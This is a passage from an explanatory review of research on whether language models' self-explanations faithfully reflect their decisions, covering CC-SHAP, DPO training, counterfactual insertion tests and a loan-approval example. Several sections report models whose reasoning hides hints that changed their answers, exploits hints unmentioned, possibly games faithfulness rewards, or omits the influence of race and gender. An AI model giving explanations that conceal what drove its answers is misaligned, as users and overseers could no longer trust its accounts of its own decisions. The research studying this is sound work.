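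The researchers also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's answers. Only 53% of these explanations were correct for Qwen. The accuracy of Qwen's own explanations fell to 69%, from 88% when it was trained on explanations of its original answers. But they still matched Qwen's behaviour better than they matched Llama's, so Qwen wasn't just copying the training explanations. This is consistent with Qwen working out what it would currently answer without the hint, which would automatically keep its explanations up to date.

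Guo, Ruis and colleagues altered the model's internal activity at many points while it processed a question. The changes that most affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation most, with a correlation of 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it. This suggests that the training made the explanations depend more on the same computations as the answers, at least for hints in multiple-choice questions.

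### Answering a question and writing an explanation

A model that correctly predicts whether removing a word would change its answer may still omit that word when explaining the answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether each insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between predicted and actual changes rose from near zero to more than 0.66. But when asked to explain their decisions, the models still struggled to mention the inserted words that had changed them.

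Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's reasoning and its final answer. They trained a model to acknowledge in its reasoning when a user's suggestion had influenced it. Its balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which is what users read. Training on the final answer worked much better, but training only on users' suggestions made the model worse at reporting the influence of other sources, such as retrieved documents.

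A lender would therefore need to train the model on the kind of explanation that applicants receive, using examples that cover many features. If the examples mostly concerned income, the model might become less accurate about the influence of debt or home ownership.

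## Preference training for agreement between answer and explanation

Doi and colleagues could construct the correct explanations automatically because each one depended on a single word. An explanation for a loan applicant may need several sentences, and many wordings could be accurate. To train a model on such explanations, researchers can have it write several and reward the ones that score best on some measure of quality. The largest experiment of this kind measures quality by attribution self-consistency, the similarity between the input attributions of a model's answer and those of its explanation.

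### How CC-SHAP compares an answer with an explanation

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduced CC-SHAP, a measure of attribution self-consistency. Suppose a language model reads a loan application and predicts repayment. The researcher uses SHAP values to estimate how much each token in the application contributed to the probability of that prediction. The model then writes an explanation. The probability of each token in the explanation also depends on the application, so the researcher estimates a separate set of SHAP values for each explanation token.

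SHAP values for different output tokens vary in size, so CC-SHAP converts them into shares before averaging. If *φ* is the SHAP value of input token *j* for output token *t*, and the output has *T* tokens, then

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} r_j^t$$

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the list of averages *c* for the answer and the list for the explanation. It equals 1 when the two lists are proportional, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

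The result shows which inputs influenced the explanation's wording, not which features the explanation names as important. Suppose home ownership decided the prediction, but the model writes that it relied on income and not on home ownership. The model would probably not have mentioned home ownership if the application hadn't, so the line about home ownership gets a large share of the attribution for the explanation. CC-SHAP can therefore give a high score to a false explanation.

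Parcalabescu and Frank argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the inputs contribute to it much as they contributed to the answer. They don't claim to measure faithfulness, because a model could meet this condition and still process the inputs differently when it answers and when it explains. The condition may not be necessary, either. An accurate explanation that went through the whole application and identified the features that didn't matter would depend on inputs that had no effect on the prediction.

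They tested 11 open models on five tasks, using 100 examples from each. On the three tasks in their main results, the average scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.19 to 0.25, so answers and explanations mostly depended on different parts of the input. Ten of the models were five base models and their chat versions, which had been further trained to follow instructions. The chat version scored higher in 13 of the 15 comparisons. On e-SNLI, for example, Mistral-7B scored −0.08 and its chat version 0.18. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore raise self-consistency even when nobody trains for it, although a base model may not write an actual explanation when asked for one.

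When a model generated different explanations for the same example, the score hardly changed, because the input contributions stayed almost the same. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this stability an advantage, but it is a drawback for training, because a score that barely depends on the explanation's content gives the model little information about which explanation to prefer.

### Training on the best and worst of five explanations

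In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) used attribution self-consistency to train models. They collected about 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions, with 428,000 explanations. CC-SHAP takes around four minutes per example, so scoring them all would have taken more than three years of computing. They instead used LIME, which took about a minute per example, and layer integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at one layer of the network as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real text.

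The questions came from ECQA (common sense), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science) and CODAH (sentence completion). The model chose an answer and then explained it five times, with random sampling to vary the wording. For each explanation, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the token scores for the answer and those for the explanation. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B answered "windy", and that answer depended mostly on the words "sails" and "windy". The explanation with the highest correlation (0.25) said that wind fills the sails, while the one with the lowest (0.08) focused on calm seas.

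The best and worst explanations form a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a prompt *x*, a preferred explanation *y*⁺ and a rejected explanation *y*⁻, DPO minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

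Here *π*_θ is the probability under the model being trained, *π*_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred explanation gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model's probabilities.

The constant *β* determines how much the model must change to lower the loss. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the preferred explanation becomes 1.3 times as likely as before and the rejected one 0.8 times as likely. With a *β* of 5.13, the setting for Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA, the loss drops to 0.08, and further change can reduce it only slightly. With a more usual *β* of 0.1, the loss would still be 0.67. The high setting keeps the model close to the original, which may be one reason the gains were small.

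### Changes in self-consistency

When the trained Llama-3.1-8B both answered and explained the ECQA questions, its mean rank correlation, multiplied by 100, rose from 18.22 to 20.58. When the original model gave the answers and the trained model only explained them, the mean rose to 20.22. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (2025), gives the full results for the second arrangement, with LIME as the attribution method.

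| Model and dataset | Worst of five | Mean | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ECQA | 5.00 → 7.20 | 18.22 → 20.22 | 31.30 → 32.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ECQA | 10.04 → 10.50 | 22.52 → 22.65 | 35.02 → 34.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | −1.90 → 1.84 | 12.01 → 15.01 | 25.72 → 28.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy | 7.97 → 8.99 | 20.72 → 21.53 | 33.14 → 34.19 |

The study's percentages make the gains look larger than they are on a scale where a perfect match scores 100. The worst ECQA explanations from Llama-3.1-8B improved by 44%, which is only 2.2 points. For the worst ARC-Easy explanations, the earlier version reports an improvement of 96.8%, which is 1.84 divided by 1.90. That percentage has no clear meaning because the starting score was negative, and the actual gain was 3.74 points. The 8-billion-parameter model's mean gains are still well outside the reported margins of error, but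 the smaller model's mean gain on ECQA is not.

Training on one dataset also raised scores on others. After training on ECQA or ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1-8B's mean score rose from 19.46 to between 21.5 and 22 on CODAH, and from 11.81 to between 13.5 and 14 on ARC-Challenge. These gains are about as large as the gain on ECQA. All four datasets are multiple-choice and the prompts were the same, so a general change in explanation style could have produced the improvement on all of them.

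The method had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. On ECQA, the scores of its worst explanations rose from 10.83 to 10.87 and those of its best from 36.98 to 37.02, while the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24. A gain of 0.04 points is too small to support any pattern, though Admoni and colleagues see the same one as in the Llama models, in which the weakest explanations gain most.

According to the published abstract, training improved self-consistency without reducing accuracy. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by less than one percentage point. In one comparison on CODAH, however, accuracy fell from 81.29% to 77.70%, or ten fewer correct answers out of about 278, which could be due to chance. Self-consistency was about the same for right and wrong answers, so a high score doesn't indicate that the answer is correct.

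Three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. The explanations were already so plausible before training that a reader could not notice a low self-consistency score.

### Supervised training on the same explanations

Admoni and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on only the best of the five explanations. Its mean score on ECQA fell from 18.22 to 10.68. Doi and colleagues, by contrast, got clear improvements from supervised training.

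The training examples differed in how much information they carried about the attribution. For Doi and colleagues, the correct answer was only the most influential word, such as "hate", so a model that learned to reproduce it had learned what the test measured. The best-scoring of five explanations has perhaps dozens of words, most of which have nothing to do with its score, and supervised training makes all of them more likely. DPO compares that explanation with a rejected one for the same answer, so the model learns mostly from the differences between them. *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving* (2024), a paper on training models to cite their sources, makes a similar argument that supervised training on good examples alone teaches surface features, such as the correct form of a citation.

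This would explain why supervised training failed to help, but not why the score fell by more than seven points. The score may have fallen because the model drifted too far from the original. DPO penalises drift through the frozen copy, and Doi and colleagues also limited it by including ordinary instruction examples in their training data. The supervised run on ECQA had neither safeguard. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) found a milder case of the same problem in models that help people reframe negative thoughts. Supervised training on the preferred texts lowered the models' coherence by 0.19 on a five-point scale, while DPO raised it by 0.08.

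After ten passes through about 7,600 examples, Llama may also have begun to write stock explanations that depended less on the question. LIME's scores for the input words would then be small and noisy, and the rank correlation would fall towards zero. A supervised run with a penalty for drift would help to separate the effects of drift and of leaving out the rejected explanations. Until someone runs it, the result shows only that one supervised set-up failed, and supervised training might still work on explanations in ordinary prose.

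### What a higher rank correlation rewards

Admoni and colleagues chose rank correlation over cosine similarity because it separated the five explanations more clearly. In their full ECQA collection, Llama-3.1-8B's worst and best explanations averaged 5.07 and 31.76 by rank correlation, but 7.70 and 8.67 by cosine similarity. They take the wider gap as a sign that rank correlation is sensitive to explanation quality.

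Noise could produce a gap as large as the observed 27 points between the best and worst explanations. A short question with its options and instructions might have 60 tokens. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 60 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the best and worst of five such correlations would differ by about 30 points on average. The choice of the best explanation can't have been entirely random, because training on it raised scores on new questions. But many of the training pairs may have been close to arbitrary. The researchers could measure this by running LIME twice on the same five explanations and checking how often the same one ranked best both times.

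Rank correlation also gives the most influential token no more weight than any other. If two rankings of 60 tokens are identical except that the most important token in one is thirty-first in the other, their Spearman correlation is still 0.97. An explanation could therefore miss the word that decided the answer and still get a nearly perfect score. Cosine similarity depends mainly on the tokens with the largest scores. On ECQA it was about 0.08 both before and after the explainer was trained, so answers and explanations still had little in common on the words that mattered most.

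### Gains that depend on the attribution method

Training a model to score well on a measure can raise the score without improving what the measure is supposed to reflect. Here, the model might just learn to write explanations that match LIME's output. Admoni and colleagues reply that cosine similarity also rose, although they trained only on rank correlation.

That reply doesn't address the concern, because both measures use the same LIME scores. If the model had learned to exploit a quirk of LIME, both could rise. A higher cosine similarity would be evidence against a narrower concern, that training had only reordered the unimportant tokens. But this evidence is weak when only the explainer was trained. Llama-3.1-8B's cosine similarity on ECQA, again multiplied by 100, went from 8.05 to 8.10, with a margin of error of 0.12. On CODAH it fell slightly.

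Admoni and colleagues ran a better test by training with one attribution method and scoring with another, and the gains largely disappeared. They trained models with integrated gradients and scored them with LIME in eight combinations of model, training data and test data. The mean rank correlation rose in four and fell in four, and no change was larger than half a point. Models trained with LIME also showed no reliable gains when scored with integrated gradients. In the published abstract, they describe the improvements as generalising robustly across domains, which fits the results for new datasets but not those for a new attribution method.

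LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same explanation best out of five about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

Admoni and colleagues suggest that the methods capture complementary aspects of a model's reasoning. Attribution methods do often differ in detail. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from speech transcripts, found that integrated gradients and a version of SHAP emphasised similar kinds of words but agreed only moderately on individual ones. But if LIME and integrated gradients each captured part of what drove an answer, they should select the same explanation as the better one at least somewhat more often than chance. Noise in the scores could have hidden such agreement, as could the heavy weight that rank correlation gives to unimportant tokens. Whatever the reason, the training didn't make explanations more self-consistent as measured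 by both methods.

These results don't show whether the explanations moved closer to SHAP values. The study refers to a test with kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from a sample of the possible feature subsets, but the appendix contains only the results for models trained with integrated gradients and scored with LIME. Since LIME and kernel SHAP both hide parts of the input and fit a linear model to the resulting outputs, gains under LIME might carry over to kernel SHAP more easily than to integrated gradients. A study that reported a gain under kernel SHAP should therefore also include a gradient method.

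### Scoring what the explanation says

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by scoring the content of an explanation instead of the inputs that influenced its wording. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, evaluate whether an explanation is sufficient to account for the answer. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, measure how strongly an explanation supports the model's prediction rather than contradicts it. When three families of open models had to detect fake hotel and product reviews, between 62% and 86% of their explanations failed to support the prediction consistently. Like Admoni and colleagues, Zhao and Daumé rank several explanations by their measure to create pairs for DPO.

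However, an explanation can strongly support a prediction without being true of the model. For each loan application, a developer could compute SHAP values for the prediction and compare them with five explanations, checking which features each explanation names and the direction it gives for each. The developer would then prefer the explanation that best fits the SHAP values. For example, an explanation that correctly named home ownership as a factor would rank above one that ruled it out. This method would need only one set of attributions per application, whereas Admoni and colleagues needed six, one for the answer and one for each explanation.

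## Tests that change the input and check the explanation

To check an explanation without computing SHAP values, a lender can change one line of the application and run the model again. If the prediction changes, that line mattered, and an accurate explanation of the new prediction should mention it. Each check takes two runs of the model, while a set of SHAP values takes hundreds. Researchers have mostly applied this test to text, by adding a hint or a single word to a question.

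### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) had models reason step by step about questions that contained misleading cues, such as a suggested answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues systematically changed the answers but did not appear in the reasoning.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reinforcement learning that, like label fine-tuning, rewarded correct answers but not accurate explanations made models acknowledge hints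 modestly more often, but the gains soon levelled off. When this training made models exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, with hints in the prompt that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

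These rates depend heavily on how the researcher words the test and counts the results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier score, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Young also counted a second way, by searching for keywords and passing unclear cases to three other models. For hints from a Stanford professor, this method gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the Claude judge. The keyword search counted any reference to the professor's opinion, but the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it.

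A keyword search also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt only asked them to select an answer, so many final answers may have contained no reasons. Zhou and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence of a real gap, because they scored whether final answers acknowledged the influence.

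### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, while an explanation written afterwards can't. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates two kinds of faithfulness. Reasoning has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on it. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short, as Lobo and colleagues did. A text has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its decision, whether the model wrote it before or after the answer.

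A model's reasoning can pass the causal test and still leave out the real reason for its answer. Suppose a hint makes a model write three arguments for option B, and those arguments lead it to choose B. Removing the arguments would change the answer, so the reasoning passes the test, but a reader wouldn't learn about the hint from it.

The order also matters for SHAP. If a model reasons about an applicant's income and the researcher then hides only the income line, the model can still read the income in its own reasoning. So the researcher has to let it write new reasoning for every combination of visible features, which makes each of the hundreds of runs much longer.

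### The correlational counterfactual test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the counterfactual test for written explanations. The test inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input. An explanation fails if the prediction changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word. A model can pass every time by repeating its whole input in the explanation, which wouldn't show which parts of the input affected the prediction.

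Siegel and colleagues' correlational counterfactual test (CCT) also takes into account mentions of words that made no difference. In one example, the text describes people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model judges the statement "The horses are scrawny." Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the text shifted 0.7 of the probability from one answer to another. The model explained that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny, so its explanation mentioned a word that had influenced its answer probabilities.

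The test measures influence by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before (*P*) and after (*Q*) the insertion. CCT is the correlation between this distance and *M*, which is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|, \qquad \mathrm{CCT} = \mathrm{corr}(M, \mathrm{TVD})$$

The two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Llama-2-70B's explanations left out 24.1% of the words that changed its answer on ECQA, the common-sense questions, and 29.3% on e-SNLI, the sentence pairs, so the ECQA explanations did better on the original test. But they did worse on CCT, scoring 0.083 against 0.411 for e-SNLI, because they were long and repeated much of the question whether or not it mattered.

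Siegel and colleagues also compared explanations written before and after the answer, using three sizes of Llama-2. Explaining first gave all three a higher CCT on ComVE, where the model picks out the sentence that violates common sense, but a lower CCT on e-SNLI, so writing the explanation first doesn't guarantee that it is more accurate.

### A worked example of Phi-CCT

CCT requires the model's answer probabilities, which developers of closed models don't always provide. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler version, Phi-CCT, which records only whether the answer changed. Suppose a researcher inserts 1,000 words, one at a time, and gets these (invented) results:

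| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Didn't change the answer | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

If *a* and *b* are the two counts in the first row and *c* and *d* those in the second, Phi-CCT is

$$\phi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{60 \times 810 - 40 \times 90}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 150 \times 850}} \approx 0.42$$

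The explanations mention 60% of the influential words and 10% of the others, which gives a score of 0.42. A model that mentioned 60% of both would do equally well on the original test but score 0 on this one. Even so, only 60 of the 150 words mentioned were influential, so a reader who assumed that every mentioned word was influential would be wrong about the other 90.

Phi-CCT also depends on what share of the inserted words are influential, meaning that they change the model's answer. If a model's explanations mentioned 60% of the influential words and 10% of the rest, Phi-CCT would be 0.52 when half the inserted words were influential, but 0.19 when only 1.4% were, the share for Qwen2.5-72B on ComVE. The explanations would be equally good in both cases. Scores from two studies, or from before and after fine-tuning, are therefore comparable only if the share of influential words is similar.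 Reporting the two mention rates separately avoids this problem.

Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models, including 34 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. This is one of the few large comparisons of explanations with and without fine-tuning, though the training wasn't aimed at explanations. The instruction-tuned models scored higher on ECQA, and the base models on e-SNLI. Much of the difference came from how many details the explanations mentioned. Among models of the same size, instruction tuning didn't clearly make models better at mentioning influential words while leaving out the rest.

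The base models did about as well, even though they had been imitating human-written explanations in their prompts. Siegel and colleagues caution that if a task has one natural solution and the model has learned it, a human-sounding explanation will usually be faithful, even if the model is only repeating what people say. This may partly explain why larger models scored higher on all the measures.

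### Reinforcement learning on mentions

Cheah and colleagues' supervised models learned to predict which insertions had changed their decisions but rarely mentioned those insertions in their explanations. The researchers also trained models by rewarding the explanations. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an influential insertion or leaves out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. For each prompt, the model writes 16 explanations. If four of them mention an influential insertion, those four get the reward and training makes them more likely. If none does, all 16 get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

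The researchers trained separate models on random words and on users' hints, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Half of the insertions in each dataset were influential, so always or never mentioning the insertion would earn the reward only half the time. The table shows Phi-CCT before and after training, on new questions from the training datasets (e-SNLI and Social-IQA) and on two datasets left out of training (ComVE and StrategyQA).

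| Insertion | Model | Training datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| User's hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| User's hint | Qwen3-8B | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

Cheah and colleagues call the transfer to other datasets consistent, but the score of 0.691 is an exception. On the held-out datasets, scores for random words stayed close to zero, and Llama's score for hints was much lower than on the training datasets.

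Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. In their discussion, Cheah and colleagues cite a score of 0.178 for Llama trained on random words and tested on hints as a sign that it had learned a general rule about disclosure. In their results table, however, 0.178 is the score for Llama trained on hints and tested on random words. The score for the direction they discuss is 0.057, hardly different from the untrained model's 0.038.

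Cheah and colleagues checked whether the trained models gamed the reward by copying the prompt to guarantee a mention of the insertion, or by writing less to avoid mistaken mentions. They found no significant increase in copied words. The trained models did write shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which Cheah and colleagues describe as a risk-averse strategy.

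Those checks would miss a simpler shortcut. The model sees its answer before explaining it, and the user's hint always suggests a wrong answer, so the hint probably caused the answer if the two match and probably had no effect otherwise. A model could score well by mentioning the hint whenever it matches the answer, and any outsider could do the same. Random words offer no such clue, which may be why the scores for them were lower. Calculating the Phi-CCT of this rule on the same data would show how much of the gain it could explain.

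An explanation can also earn the reward if it mentions what influenced the answer but doesn't identify it as an influence. In one example, a user's remark that a colleague had chosen C changed Qwen's answer from B to C. After training, Qwen gave its usual argument for C and added that the colleague's answer was correct. This counted as a mention, but it reads as if Qwen had reached the answer independently and then checked the colleague's.

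The comparison isn't quite fair to the supervised models. They were trained to answer yes or no to whether an insertion mattered, while the reinforcement-learning models were trained to write explanations. Cheah and colleagues could have also trained a supervised model on the explanations that were rewarded. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that reinforcement learning was necessary.

They also identified the influential insertions only once, using the original model, and didn't update the results as training changed it. According to the limitations section, the evaluation also used the original model's decisions, but according to the description of the training, it used the trained model's current decisions. If the limitations section is right, the scores show how well the trained model explains the original model's decisions. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure how much the decisions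 had changed, or whether the models had become less accurate at the tasks.

### Counterfactuals that a model proposes

The model being tested can also write the changed input. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had three small models classify 200 food recalls by type of hazard and 200 film-review excerpts by sentiment. They then prompted the models to list the phrases that had most influenced each classification and, in a separate conversation, to edit the text as little as possible so that the classification would change.

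On the recalls, the named phrases tended to match both the words that human annotators had marked and the Input×Gradient scores. On the reviews, they matched the annotators' words to varying degrees but did not correlate with any of the three attribution methods tested. Randl and colleagues think the models were imitating human judgement. A word like "salmonella" is the obvious choice for a person and also drives the prediction, so the phrases and the attributions can agree even if neither depends on the other. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues extended the work to a third task and to models with up to 70 billion parameters. They described such phrases as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

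A rewritten text is easier to verify, because the researcher can run the model on it and see whether the answer changes. In the 2024 experiments, the two larger models succeeded on about 95% of the reviews, but no model succeeded on more than 41% of the recalls. In some failures, the model found the right word but didn't make a useful change. Llama-3-8B sometimes replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard, and the Gemma models only put asterisks around the word.

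The 2025 study solves this by generating several varied rewrites and keeping those that work. Llama's rewrites worked 29% of the time on the recalls. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, nine attempts would produce at least one working rewrite about 95% of the time. Nine rewrites and nine checks take 18 runs of the model. Randl and colleagues found their method 16 times faster than SHAP on average. But it gives less information, because a working rewrite shows one change that alters the answer, while SHAP scores every feature.

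A counterfactual that passes the check is correct even if another model wrote it or a program produced it by swapping words at random. A lender can therefore rely on it, but passing the check provides little evidence about whether the model can accurately describe how it makes decisions.

A true counterfactual can still mislead if it changes too much. Suppose a model refuses a loan to someone who earns $40,000, and its explanation is that an income of $500,000 would have led to approval. That may be correct, but it is useless if $45,000 would have been enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between changing the answer and changing the input as little as possible. The models didn't predict their own responses unless prompted, and prompting them to do so brought no significant improvement. For a single number such as income, the lender can find the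 threshold without the model's explanation by testing incomes between the two figures. Halving the range nine times would narrow it to less than $1,000, provided that the decision changes only once within the range.

Asking for smaller changes may not be enough either. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that when the prompt guided models with rationales, the models made smaller edits that matched human judgement better, but those edits changed the models' decisions less often.

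### What the insertions miss

The tests cover only the changes a researcher tries. Siegel and colleagues insert single adjectives and adverbs, which reveals little about the nouns, numbers and names already in the text. They also point out that insertions, like word erasure, can miss redundant reasons. If one missed payment is enough for a refusal, adding a second won't change the decision. An explanation that cites the second will then count as mentioning something irrelevant.

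Searching an explanation for the inserted word is also crude, because it misses synonyms and counts "the applicant's address is irrelevant" as a mention of the address. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

Inserting words often produces odd sentences. Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5% of insertions that a language model rated most natural, and one of the resulting sentences still describes a class that might "exultantly enjoy a field trip". In Cheah and colleagues' data, someone gives directions "in an tutorially organized fashion". A model's explanation may include such a word because it is strange, and might omit an ordinary word that influenced the model's answer equally. On a loan form, a researcher could avoid this by replacing a value with another realistic one.

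Tests that use random words also don't check for reasons that a model has learned not to state. Siegel and colleagues warn that results from ordinary questions could overestimate faithfulness if models mainly conceal reasons that people would disapprove of. They describe an experiment on hiring, loan approval and university admissions in which eight models' explanations left out the influence of race, gender, religion and the formality of an applicant's writing.

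### When the test and SHAP disagree

Suppose a lender approves loans when the model's repayment probability is above 0.50. An applicant with a mortgage gets 0.52. The researcher changes "mortgage" to "rent", the probability drops to 0.48, and the lender refuses the loan. In this invented model, the features have separate effects that add up, and the average prediction is 0.60. The changed application has these SHAP values.

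| Feature | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −0.18 |
| Income | +0.10 |
| Home ownership | −0.04 |

If the model explains that it refused the loan because the applicant rents, the explanation passes the test, since it mentions the change that altered the decision. But it disagrees with SHAP, which ranks home ownership last. If the model writes that high debts outweighed a good income, it names the two features with the largest SHAP values and gets both directions right, but it fails the test because it leaves out home ownership. Both explanations are true, because the debt ratio contributed most to the low probability and renting brought it below the threshold.

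An explanation that mentioned all three features would pass even if it said that renting had helped the applicant, because the test doesn't measure how much each feature mattered or in which direction. The result also depends on which line the researcher changes. Cutting the debt ratio far enough would turn the refusal into an approval, and a test of that change would support the explanation about debts.

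The researcher could change each feature in turn and record how much the probability changes instead of whether the decision changes. Because this model is additive, averaging those changes over many other applicants' values would give the SHAP values. In a model with interactions, the average would give only one term of the Shapley formula, as word erasure does.
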